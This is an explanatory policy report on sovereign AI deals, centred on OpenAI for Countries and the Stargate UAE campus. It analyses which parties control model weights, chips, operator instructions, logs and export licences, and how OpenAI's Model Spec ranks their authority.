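# Sovereign AI Deals: Who Controls a Frontier Model Adapted for a Foreign State

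## What sovereign AI deals offer and what controlling a model involves

A sovereign AI deal is an agreement that gives a state AI infrastructure, AI models or both, with some promise of national control. Since 2025, many states without a leading AI company of their own have signed such deals with foreign ones, most of them American. The deals vary widely in size. The United Arab Emirates is getting a data-centre campus through one, while one that Chile signed in November 2026 consists mainly of plans to train civil servants and advise start-ups.

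Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, written by researchers from Stanford and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after a June 2026 workshop, calls AI sovereignty "politically potent but analytically ambiguous". Some people use the term to mean that a country makes everything itself, which Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) regard as practically impossible in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*. They prefer a weaker definition, in which a state can make independent decisions about how it develops, deploys and governs AI while still depending on others to some degree. Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) uses a similar definition, and the deals offer this weaker kind of sovereignty.

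States sign sovereign AI deals partly because most cannot build a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, wrote in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) that only a small number of countries are in a position to develop one. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that claim, but Meinhardt and colleagues, who criticise the company's programme, agree that the cost and difficulty rule it out for most countries.

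A government could buy ordinary subscriptions, but worries about fit and dependence put many off. Models that foreign companies train on foreign data may carry foreign values and do badly in the local language, and a foreign supplier answers to a foreign government. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, counts the legal risk of relying on foreign cloud and AI providers, especially American ones, as a growing national security motive for middle powers. A country can also host computing capacity without controlling it. Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over about 0.1%, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026).

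### What OpenAI offered in May 2025

The chip designer Nvidia did much to create this market. In 2023 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was telling audiences that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI, and Nvidia sold the equipment to do it. OpenAI came later, selling what Meinhardt and colleagues describe as access to AI capabilities rather than ownership. Its best models are proprietary, customers cannot retrain them independently, and the company has said it does not aim to help countries own their models.

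OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Countries on 7 May of that year as an extension of Stargate, the American data-centre project it had announced in January with Oracle and SoftBank. The terms were general, and they ran in both directions:

- OpenAI would help partner countries build data centres on their own soil, which would support "the sovereignty of a country's data" and make it easier to customize AI.
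- Citizens would get a customized ChatGPT, in their own language and fitted to their culture, for uses such as healthcare, education and public services.
- OpenAI would keep developing the security and safety controls around its models, including the physical security of the data centres.
- OpenAI and the country would raise a national start-up fund together, with local money as well as OpenAI's.
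- The partner country would also invest in expanding Stargate.

All of this was to happen "in coordination with the US government", and the first phase had a target of ten projects.

The investment clause in the launch text referred to a "global" Stargate Project. Days later, in a short paper on security, OpenAI described the same commitment as one to expand "our Stargate project here in the U.S.", and listed keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America among the programme's three guiding principles. So a country that joined on these terms would get a data centre at home and help pay for the larger ones abroad.

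OpenAI publicly justified the programme by appealing to "democratic AI". By this it meant, among other things, that people should decide for themselves how they use AI, companies should compete in an open market, and governments should be kept from using the technology "to amass control". It described the alternative as authoritarian AI that would consolidate power. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, was blunter about the rivalry with China in Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, speaking of a window in which the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. A month later, OpenAI (2025) added the economic argument that "infrastructure is destiny" and that AI, like electricity, makes a country stronger.

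The customer is a government, yet one of the stated aims is to stop governments from using AI to amass control. Serving a settled democracy may rarely conflict with that aim, but Stargate's first major foreign partner was the UAE, which the monitoring group Freedom House classifies as "not free". OpenAI's answer, which Meinhardt and colleagues quote, is that working with non-democratic governments can help them become more liberal. Nothing in the launch terms would make this political prediction come true.

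The launch also did not settle how far a government could reshape the model, which Axios identified at the time as one of the big open questions. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, described the division of labour to Fortune (2025): "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering." The analogy is imperfect because a driver can usually keep the car if the manufacturer changes its mind, while a government may lose access to the model.

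Countries have since often received much less than the full package. Meinhardt and colleagues found 18 OpenAI for Countries initiatives under way by June 2026, of which about half involved Stargate and six dealt only with education. The Chilean agreement offers even less. *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it is a non-binding memorandum with the science ministry and contains no commitment to invest or to buy anything. The two sides will "explore" AI for the ministry's paperwork and agree the details later. OpenAI announced even this limited partnership with the support of a US Commerce Department programme for exporting American AI.

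### The layers of control

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To get an answer from it, someone has to load the file onto powerful chips and run the calculation, which is called inference. A citizen's question reaches those chips through an application. On the way, the question is combined with instructions and checked, and it may be logged. Different parties can control the weights, chips, application, instructions, checks and records, and what each party can do depends on which of these it controls.

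**Chips and power** come first. Whoever controls them decides whether any model runs and whose work goes first. This control is coarse, because chips are of little use without a model to run on them. Most countries also depend on foreign companies and governments for chips. Nvidia dominates the design of advanced AI chips, and exporting them can require a licence from the US government. Kazakhstan waited a long time for its first supercomputer because of American controls on Nvidia chips.

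**The building** is within reach of the host state's police and courts, so a determined government could seize the machines inside or switch off the electricity. Using the machines would be harder, because cloud companies run them through a "control plane", the management software that starts machines, assigns work to them and determines who may log in. Amro Awad, one of the Oxford researchers, told British parliamentarians that if foreign providers or their governments restricted access, "the physical servers in UK data centres could become unusable". Having servers on its territory therefore gives a government little assurance that it can rely on them.

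Cloud companies sell several remedies for this, which Meinhardt and colleagues sort by who runs the machines. Microsoft runs everything in its Sovereign Public Cloud, but the customer can hold the encryption keys and withdraw them. In France, two local companies, S3NS and Bleu, run clouds on Google's and Microsoft's technology respectively, which is meant to keep the data under European law. Military and intelligence customers tend to buy fully disconnected systems. Local staff with security clearance manage these systems, which should keep running despite a foreign order to shut them down. Some of them may be less disconnected than advertised.

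**The weights** matter more than anything else on the list. Whoever holds a usable copy and has enough computing power can run the model for as long as they like and alter it as they please. Storing the weights inside a country does not necessarily give the state this control. The developer, the company that trains the model, can keep a copy locked on servers there, so that local machines produce the answers but nobody local can copy or open the file. OpenAI's security paper strongly suggests this kind of arrangement, since it states that no person or entity gets access to the company's models without its direct approval. By contrast, anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. When OpenAI released models of this kind in August 2025, it recommended them for places where data cannot leave the country and a third party's cloud is not an option. A state that downloads one has a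 usable copy of that model's weights, but does not get the company's proprietary models.

A state that has the weights can do **post-training**, the further training of a finished base model that shapes how it answers. Post-training can change what a model refuses, or which side of a disputed history it tells first. It is the most discreet way to give a model a point of view, because it leaves no written instruction for an outsider to find. A state without the weights has to ask the developer to do it. OpenAI's partner countries can have models adapted to local needs, in some cases with local data, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying system.

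Most governments will steer the model through **the operator's instructions**, a text the model receives before each user's question. The operator is the organisation that builds a service on the model, here often a ministry or a state-linked company. Its instructions might set the language, permitted topics and tone. Changing them takes minutes and needs no machine-learning staff, but the model's training limits what they can do.

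**Filters** are separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They can block a subject completely without changing the model. An operator can install filters in its own application, and the developer can run others on its own systems. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) notes that monitoring and policy enforcement lie outside the model and that users interact with the whole system. A user who finds a topic missing may be unable to tell which part of the system removed it.

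**Usage logs** record who asked the model what. They are a developer's main way of noticing that a customer is breaking the rules, but they can also show a government what its citizens are worried about. Many deals promise data residency, a commitment to store, and sometimes process, a customer's data inside a given country. That promise covers where the logs are kept but not who may read them, and a citizen might prefer that they were kept in another country.

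**Updates** matter because a state can keep its service and still fall behind. A service that was at the frontier at launch will be ordinary two years later unless the developer keeps supplying new models. OpenAI evaluates the risks of each new model before deploying it, and warns in its security paper that some advanced models may be "incompatible with certain deployment environments". The US government can also influence who gets new models. In June 2026, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol first to about 20 partners that the government had approved, according to *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026).

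**Law** affects every other layer, and in these deals at least two countries' laws apply. The host state can regulate what happens on its territory. The United States can give orders to an American developer wherever its customers are, and it did so in the same month. On 12 June, the American developer Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its newest models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic disabled the models for all customers. The Commerce Department ended the directive on 30 June, according to the regulation tracker Digital Policy Alert. Those eighteen days could have disrupted a hospital or tax office that relied on the models.

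### Principals and the order of authority

A principal is a party whose instructions an AI system is built to follow. A model in public use has several principals, whose instructions sometimes conflict, so developers train their models to rank them. OpenAI publishes its ranking in the *Model Spec*, a document on how its models should behave. OpenAI uses "developer" for a customer who builds on its API, the connection through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. This report calls that customer the operator, as defined above, and uses "developer" only for the company that trained the model.

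With the names adjusted, the order in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) is as follows:

| Level | Where the instruction comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI's fixed rules | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the *Model Spec* or in messages it adds to a conversation | Root rules |
| Operator | The organisation that builds the service, plus some defaults OpenAI supplies | Root and system rules |
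| User | The person asking, plus some defaults OpenAI supplies | All of the above |
| Guideline | OpenAI's defaults on matters such as style | All of the above, even by implication |

When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher level. If both come from the same level, it should follow the later one. Text that the model reads, such as a web page or a quoted document, has no authority unless someone at a higher level grants it some. OpenAI keeps the root rules few, and they are mostly prohibitions. They cover things such as catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law, though it is unclear whose laws apply to a model that serves dozens of countries. Much of the rest consists of defaults that operators and users may change.

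No state has its own level in this order. A host government can enter it only by taking an existing role, usually the operator's, or by persuading OpenAI to write instructions at a higher level on its behalf. The US government influences the model indirectly, by acting on OpenAI.

Suppose a pensions ministry builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model through the API. The ministry instructs the model to answer in the national language, discuss only pensions and present the government's pension reform favourably. A citizen then asks for the opposition's case against the reform. Under OpenAI's published rules, the model should mostly follow the ministry's instructions. Keeping to a topic is an ordinary operator instruction. The ministry can also ask for a favourable slant, because objectivity is only a default and operators can change the model's point of view if they do so explicitly. The citizen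 can insist, but a user's message ranks below the operator's. OpenAI places some limit on the slant by forbidding the use of its models for manipulation at scale, though reasonable people could disagree about when a government's promotion of its own reform becomes manipulation.

Now the ministry adds a line telling the model to note the name of anyone who seems to be organising protests. The model should refuse, because the request conflicts with OpenAI's red-line principles, which rule out persecution and mass surveillance in every deployment and override anything the ministry writes. OpenAI can also add system messages that take priority over the ministry's instructions, and the ministry may not know they exist.

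The ministry therefore has real but limited power, and the limits are weaker than they look. Citizens' questions pass through the ministry's own application, so it can keep a copy and search it for protesters with another program, such as an open-weight model. The model's refusal is also uncertain, because OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the *Model Spec*. The ministry's freedom also depends on the product. OpenAI makes additional promises about objectivity and transparency for ChatGPT itself, which it encourages but does not require API customers to follow, so the ministry would have less freedom to slant a national edition of ChatGPT than a chatbot of its own.

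This report uses "effective principal" to mean the party whose wishes prevail in practice when the principals disagree. The example has more than one. The ministry prevails on the tone of an answer about pensions, and OpenAI prevails on the list of protesters, at least inside the model. If Washington orders the service closed to foreigners, Washington prevails, even though the model never receives its instructions.

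### Four questions for any deal

The question "who controls the model?" is too broad to be very useful, because the effective principal changes with the subject of the dispute. Four narrower questions are more useful.

1. **Who can change the model's behaviour?** Operator instructions and post-training both count as change, and a contract that promises "customization" may mean either. An operator that can only write instructions has to work within whatever the developer's training allows.

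2. **Who can see how people use it?** This covers the logs, but also the developer's monitoring and any access a court or security service can demand. A deal that keeps every record inside the country may protect citizens from foreign agencies and expose them to their own.

3. **Who can forbid a use?** A developer can do it through training, through filters or on paper. OpenAI wrote several contractual restrictions into its agreement with the US Department of War, so a company can at least ask a powerful government to accept limits. Enforcing them is harder if the developer cannot see what the customer is doing, which is why a state that wins on the second question may quietly win on this one too.

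4. **Who can cut the service off, and who could keep it running alone?** Several parties can usually manage the first. The developer can withdraw the model, Washington can order it to, and the host state can pull the plug. Keeping the service going against the others' wishes takes a usable copy of the weights, working chips that nobody abroad can lock, electricity, and people who know how to run it all. Even then the model stays as it was on the day the updates stopped.

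## The Stargate UAE campus and the chips it runs on

The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious sovereign AI deal so far. It includes the UAE–US AI Campus, a plan for 5 gigawatts of data centres in Abu Dhabi, which would use about as much electricity as five large nuclear reactors produce. Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, is a 1-gigawatt cluster inside the campus. The buildings finished by December 2026 have room for 200 megawatts, a fifth of the cluster and 4% of the campus.

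Presidents Donald Trump and Mohamed bin Zayed unveiled the campus on 15 May 2025. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) presents it as a regional platform from which American companies could serve nearly half of the world's population. The computing power is reserved for "US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers" (hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies), so most Emirati ministries and businesses would rent it from those companies. The two governments also promised tighter checks on the companies' customers. A week later, at the launch of Stargate UAE, Oracle's chairman Larry Ellison nevertheless said that the project "sets a new standard for digital sovereignty".

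### Who builds, runs and pays for it

G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, is building the campus through its data-centre unit, Khazna. OpenAI and Oracle will operate Stargate UAE, according to *Global tech alliance launches 'Stargate UAE'* (mohamedbinzayed.ae, 2025), the launch statement on the Emirati president's website. Nvidia supplies the chips, in GB300 systems, and Cisco supplies the networking and its security. SoftBank is also a partner, but the statement doesn't specify its role.

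Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, chairs G42. The company's outside shareholders include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi state fund Mubadala, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*, but Reuters describes the sheikh as controlling it. A dispute with G42, the builder of OpenAI's data centre, would therefore put OpenAI at odds with the man in charge of Emirati security.

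It is less clear who pays for Stargate UAE. A Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), puts the cost at $30 billion. Neither the launch statement nor the Commerce Department's announcement gives each partner's share. Commerce says only that G42 is leading a consortium with American companies to build and invest. G42 seems to be buying chips for the cluster, because its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said in January 2026 that the company's first deliveries would bring the initial 200 megawatts online. If so, Americans will operate at least some hardware that an Emirati company owns.

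### Construction and the war with Iran

The partners originally expected the first 200 megawatts to go live in 2026. Khazna announced in December that it had finished the two buildings for them, and Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that the site was entering commissioning, when engineers test the power, cooling and machines before use. Khazna was also preparing for the next phase. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) notes that it was about to deliver a separate 100-megawatt data centre in the emirate of Ajman. The remaining 4.8 gigawatts of the campus are still to come.

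The chips may not all go where the partners first planned. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, and Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a potential target and showed a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has also attacked.

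In September, six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country to replace the single campus. Officials were considering putting some buildings underground and housing the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Three sources mentioned missile interceptors and jamming equipment. The first phase would go ahead with some extra protection.

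All of this comes from anonymous sources, and Reuters could not establish how close the new plan was to final. G42 did not clearly deny it, saying that work was progressing as planned but that the details were under "continuous review". Such a redesign would give the host state a bigger role, since neither OpenAI nor Oracle can provide air defences. It would also give American officials more sites to check.

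### How Washington released the chips

G42 has gained access to American chips in stages, and it made concessions for them from the start. Bloomberg's *G42 Made Secret Pact to Divest From China Before Microsoft Deal* (2024) reported that the company reached an understanding in 2023 with the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export licensing. G42 would reduce its presence in China or face possible punishment.

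Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, took a seat on its board and gained the right to audit how G42 used Microsoft's technology. G42 had removed equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, and it moved work onto Microsoft's cloud. The Biden administration let Microsoft sell advanced AI technology to the UAE that year on strict security conditions, which included G42 cutting ties with Chinese technology firms and engineers, according to the Washington think tank CEPA. CEPA is sceptical about enforcement, however, and describes the responsible US agency as understaffed and poorly equipped.

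The Trump administration abandoned its predecessor's global limits on chip exports in May 2025 and negotiated with the UAE directly. Fortune (2025) described a draft deal that would let the country import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year. G42 would get a fifth of them, and American companies building data centres in the UAE would get the rest.

Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reported that in October 2025 the US approved chip exports to the UAE for American companies such as Oracle first, leaving out G42. A G42 spokesperson responded that the company could safely own the chips and had "gold-standard" measures to keep them from reaching China.

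G42 got its approval in November, for up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that the approval depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS would monitor. Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) gives the amount as chips with the computing power of 35,000 GB300 processors. Either amount is roughly a third of what the May draft would have given G42 in a single year.

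### The rule of July 2026

On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced much of this case-by-case bargaining with a list of exempt buyers. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, published in the Federal Register, still requires a licence for advanced AI chips going to the UAE, except when the buyer is on the list.

| Buyer | Needs a licence for advanced AI chips? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | No | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
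| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice otherwise |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | No | No expiry date |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | Yes | BIS "intends to favorably review" applications |
| Any other company in the UAE | Yes | May ask BIS to add it to the list |

The exemption applies only if the final recipient and every end user are on the list. G42 cannot use it to pass chips to an unlisted Emirati company, and Mubadala would need a licence for its own chips because it is state-owned. Separate American restrictions on dangerous uses and on particular users still apply to listed buyers. BIS also keeps an export control officer in the UAE.

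A company that wants to join the list applies to BIS. The US commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. The UAE government has no formal part in the decision.

The rule contains no procedure for removing anyone from the list. BIS made it without advance notice or public comment, because export control rules are exempt from those requirements, so it could presumably remove a name just as quickly. Under the rule's preamble, G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again, but the law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) points out that the rule never defines that phrase. The binding text, read literally, is stricter, because the permission lapses on that date unless BIS acts, even if G42 has become a U.S. company by then.

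G42 appears to be taking the deadline seriously. In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment. A sale would be an odd outcome for a sovereign AI project, because the UAE would give up majority ownership of its national AI company to secure the company's chips.

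The Next Web takes the talks as evidence that the UAE "still cannot buy chips on a permanent licence". That is true of G42, but the exemption for government agencies has no end date. If G42 lost its place, a ministry could still import chips. However, the exemption doesn't cover contractors, so the ministry might have to run the chips itself, and few ministries know how to run a large AI cluster.

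### G42's Regulated Technology Environment

American officials worry that chips could be smuggled, and also that a Chinese company could use chips in Abu Dhabi over the internet, so they want to know who logs in as well as where the hardware is. G42's answer is its Regulated Technology Environment, a compliance framework for controlled chips. Middle East AI News' *US affirms 'ironclad' commitments in UAE AI Agreement* describes it as following jointly agreed requirements, including NIST SP 800-53, an American government catalogue of security controls. These cover areas such as building and system access, staff vetting, and records of staff activity.

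Bloomberg's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026) reports that, after American and Emirati officials met in March 2026, the State Department called the environment "already operational" but also acknowledged G42's progress in building it. It seems to be only partly finished, with some of it already in use.

The unfinished part may include the most intrusive feature, a "common operating picture". Jacob Helberg, a US undersecretary of state, told Congress in February that G42 had agreed to build it. It would let American policymakers confirm that nobody was using G42's clusters in ways that broke US export rules. The joint statement, which UAE Preferred reproduces, says only that G42 and its American partners are "exploring" the idea. If they build it, the United States could monitor how an Emirati company's machines are used on Emirati soil. How much it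 would learn about ordinary users depends on whether the system records only which organisations rent the machines or also what they do with them.

The framework protects American interests in the chips but does not govern the output of the models that run on them. A government chatbot could give Emirati citizens thoroughly biased answers without breaching it.

### What possession of the machines gives the state

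OpenAI's models already run in the UAE. *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a government pilot, covered in a later section, uses chips in data centres inside the country through OpenAI's local inference service. That was in early November, before commissioning of the campus had begun, so the service presumably runs in other buildings. Local inference requires the models' weights to be on local machines, so some version of them is probably in the UAE now.

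In its paper on security abroad, OpenAI lists "hardware-backed security", strong cryptography and defences against insiders among its protections, but it does not explain how they fit together. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the encrypted file to the data centre.
2. When a machine starts, its chip produces a signed report of the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built into it.
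3. A server under the developer's control checks the report. If it approves of the software, it releases the key that unlocks the weights.
4. The chip decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which even the machine's administrator should be unable to read.

If OpenAI used a system like this and then left the UAE after a dispute, it would stop releasing keys, and each machine would lose the model the next time it restarted, if not sooner. The state would still have the buildings, the chips and an encrypted model file. It could copy the file, but it could not run or alter the model without the key.

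The state could try to break the protection. It would have the machines, plenty of time and expert help, and it could put pressure on local staff. Hardware security is much better at stopping a remote intruder than an attacker who can take the machine apart, so a wealthy government might succeed. OpenAI's paper offers no assurance about what would happen to weights abroad if a partnership ended. The strongest deterrent may be political, because a government caught stealing an American company's weights would probably lose its supply of American chips, and the stolen model would soon be out of date.

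OpenAI can also limit its potential losses in advance, because it reviews each new model and could decide to keep the strongest ones out of the UAE. The Emirati government might then host a great deal of computing power but still have to use the best model on servers in another country.

The chips would still be valuable without OpenAI. G42 could load them with an open-weight model, such as one of those OpenAI released in 2025, and adapt it however the government wanted. If Oracle had left too, local engineers would first have to replace the software that runs the cluster. The state would then fully control a model, though a weaker one than it had before.

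### Emirati money in America

According to Reuters, the UAE agreed to invest in Stargate's American data centres and to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls the investments "matching", which suggests that the UAE should spend in America in some proportion to what it builds at home.

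The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its foreign trade minister said in July 2026 that it was ahead of schedule. It is unclear how much has been invested so far. The July rule refers to UAE investment "valued at over $1 trillion" as though the money had already arrived, while Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026), published the same week, describes more than $1 trillion as a pledge.

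Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return for the rule. The announcement gives them some support, since on investment it says only that the UAE reaffirmed what it had agreed in May 2025. The official justification relies more on the UAE's help in the war with Iran and its status as a defence partner.

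Emirati money also goes into OpenAI itself through MGX, another company that Sheikh Tahnoon chairs. Its founding partners are G42 and Mubadala. According to *OpenAI is in talks with Abu Dhabi's MGX and BlackRock* (Stanciuc, 2026), MGX already has stakes in OpenAI and in its rivals Anthropic and xAI. In October 2026, MGX was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion by a group of Emirati funds in a $30 billion OpenAI round. A month later, *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) still described the round as "potential". That same week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed agreements in Abu Dhabi with the government, Mubadala and a G42 subsidiary.

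At the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was asking for, $10 billion would buy about 0.7% of the company, which is too little to give an investor a say over how a model answers. Any influence would come from the sheikh's combined roles. He chairs both the company building OpenAI's data centre and a fund that OpenAI is asking for money, and he advises a government that is also OpenAI's customer. OpenAI would have commercial reasons to avoid offending him even if he never asked for anything. There is no public evidence that he has used this position to influence a model.

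The UAE may have influence in Washington too. Four days before Trump's second inauguration, Emirati officials and companies bought almost half of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for half a billion dollars, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *New report reveals how the United Arab Emirates*. The report, by the committee's Democratic staff, lists at least ten later administration decisions that favoured the UAE. MGX also used World Liberty's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the crypto exchange Binance. When the July rule singled out MGX for favourable treatment, Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, demanded that the commerce secretary testify, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC story.

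The report comes from the president's opponents, and a favourable decision after a payment does not prove that the payment caused it. Helberg rejected the suggestion at the February hearing, saying that the US wanted to export AI chips anyway. The November approval partly supports him, since Saudi Arabia's Humain received the same allowance as G42 on the same day. The July rule supports him less, because it gave the UAE a status that no other country in the Middle East has. The war could be an innocent explanation for that, and nobody has made a formal finding of wrongdoing.

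Washington still has more leverage than the UAE, whatever influence the UAE's investments have bought. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* argues that only the United States can supply high-end chips at scale, because export controls on chipmaking tools limit the number and quality of chips China can produce. The UAE could take its money elsewhere more easily than OpenAI could replace that money, but the UAE has no comparable source of chips.

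### The four questions at the campus

OpenAI can change the model's behaviour through training and through the instructions it adds. Building the data centre or owning its chips does not give G42 that ability. An Emirati ministry that wants different behaviour has to write operator instructions or ask OpenAI for a customized model, as it would if the machines were in Texas.

**Who can see how people use it?** OpenAI and Oracle, as operators, are best placed to see this. The Emirati authorities could demand records under their own law, and OpenAI would find it harder to refuse with staff and equipment in the country. American officials may get a partial view through the common operating picture, at least of the clusters G42 owns.

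OpenAI can forbid particular uses of its own models, and the UAE can ban uses on its territory. The United States can act through the chips, by refusing a licence or restricting a particular user. If the UAE wants something that OpenAI forbids, it can try running an open-weight model on chips that G42 controls. OpenAI would have no say in that, although American export restrictions would still apply.

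OpenAI, the US government and the UAE could each end the service, and an Iranian missile might interrupt it. None of the three could keep OpenAI's models running at the campus against the wishes of the other two. The UAE comes closest to independence when it runs an open-weight model. The April 2027 deadline limits new deliveries to G42 but does not require G42 to return the chips it already has, so the installed machines could keep working for years. G42 would need American permission to replace them as they failed or aged.

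## OpenAI's rules for country versions of ChatGPT and the pilot in Estonia

Hosting the machines that run an OpenAI model gives a state little say over what the model tells its citizens. A government that wants answers fitted to its own laws and values has to work within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI published its rules for country versions on 6 February 2026 in a statement on localization (adapting a model or service to a country's language, law and norms). Governments had told the company that they wanted "sovereign AI they can build with us", not just a translation. OpenAI offered to adapt one global model to each country, within limits.

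OpenAI took most of the limits from its public *Model Spec*, which had contained them since at least October 2025. They form two lists. One applies to every use of OpenAI's models, and the other only to services that OpenAI provides directly to consumers. How much a government can change depends largely on whether the second list also applies to its version.

### What OpenAI promises

OpenAI calls the limits on every deployment its red-line principles, and it applies them to OpenAI for Countries too:

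- OpenAI will not allow its models to enable severe harms such as violence, weapons of mass destruction, terrorism, persecution or mass surveillance. In the *Model Spec*, OpenAI (2025) also names torture, forced labour, cyber weapons and child abuse.
- It will not allow anyone to use them for "targeted or scaled exclusion", for manipulation, to undermine human autonomy or to erode participation in civic processes.
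- It will safeguard people's privacy when they use AI.

For consumer services such as ChatGPT, OpenAI makes further promises:

- People should have easy access to trustworthy information that is critical to their safety.
- OpenAI may adjust the language and tone of answers for a country, but the facts themselves, and the balance between them, must stay the same.
- People should be able to see the important rules behind the model's behaviour. If the law makes OpenAI leave something out, each answer must tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. Answers must also identify anything OpenAI has added.

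OpenAI's promises to consumers are easier to check than its red lines. Anyone can ask ChatGPT the same question in two countries and compare the answers. Persecution is harder to recognise from outside because governments usually describe it as law enforcement, and OpenAI would have to judge whether that description is accurate.

OpenAI's promise about facts is weaker in the *Model Spec* than in the February statement. The *Spec* includes an exception for localization "as it relates to legal compliance", so a law can change the substance of an answer as long as ChatGPT tells the user about the change.

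The promise also leaves a gap around subjects that a government would rather avoid. It covers only principles above the guideline level, the lowest in OpenAI's order of authority, and OpenAI's rule that no topic is off limits is a guideline. A localized ChatGPT could apparently set that rule aside. OpenAI's example of a violation is an answer that describes Tiananmen Square's place in Chinese history but leaves out the massacre. Such an answer would probably also break the objectivity rule, which is one level higher and would still apply, so the gap may not matter much in practice.

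### Which list covers a government's version

A national edition that OpenAI ran itself and offered directly to citizens would clearly fall under both the red lines and the consumer promises. The consumer promises are optional for API customers, such as a ministry that builds its own chatbot, and for administrators of an organisation's ChatGPT subscriptions, because OpenAI says they "may not make sense in all cases". The red lines and OpenAI's usage policies still apply to all of these customers.

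Sovereign AI deals can produce arrangements in between. Suppose OpenAI adapts the model, a state-linked company runs the app, and the app carries both ChatGPT's name and the ministry's crest. The consumer promises cover "first-party" products, but the *Spec*'s definitions don't include that term. Whether the app counts as first-party could depend on who hosts it, who has the contract with its users or whose name is on it. The UAE's version, which the next section covers, raises the same problem.

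Two passages in the *Spec* suggest that users of a government's version might be entitled to more than the lists imply. The first concerns objectivity. OpenAI normally lets operators give a model a point of view, but "where objectivity is expected", and "particularly" in consumer ChatGPT, the model must not let a third party introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions. The word "particularly" implies that people may expect objectivity elsewhere too, and a citizen could reasonably expect it from the tax office.

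The other passage concerns the duty to tell users about omissions that the law requires. OpenAI's February statement listed this duty among the consumer promises, but the *Spec* also includes it in a general section on obeying the law, which covers any "local deployment" and which operators cannot override. Read literally, that section would require a ministry's chatbot to tell users when it leaves something out because the law requires it. It is unclear whether OpenAI intends the duty to apply beyond its consumer products.

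Even on the stricter reading, a government could avoid the duty fairly easily. The duty applies when the law is the reason for an omission, but an operator may also restrict topics for its own reasons. A government that runs the chatbot is the operator, so it can tell the model to avoid a subject without mentioning any law. By default, the model should not follow such an instruction without saying so if that would mislead the user, but OpenAI makes an exception for instructions the operator has explicitly marked as confidential.

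OpenAI itself could also bias a country's version through the system messages it can add to a conversation. The company said in March 2026 that it promises never to use these to "intentionally compromise objectivity", but this promise too covers only first-party products.

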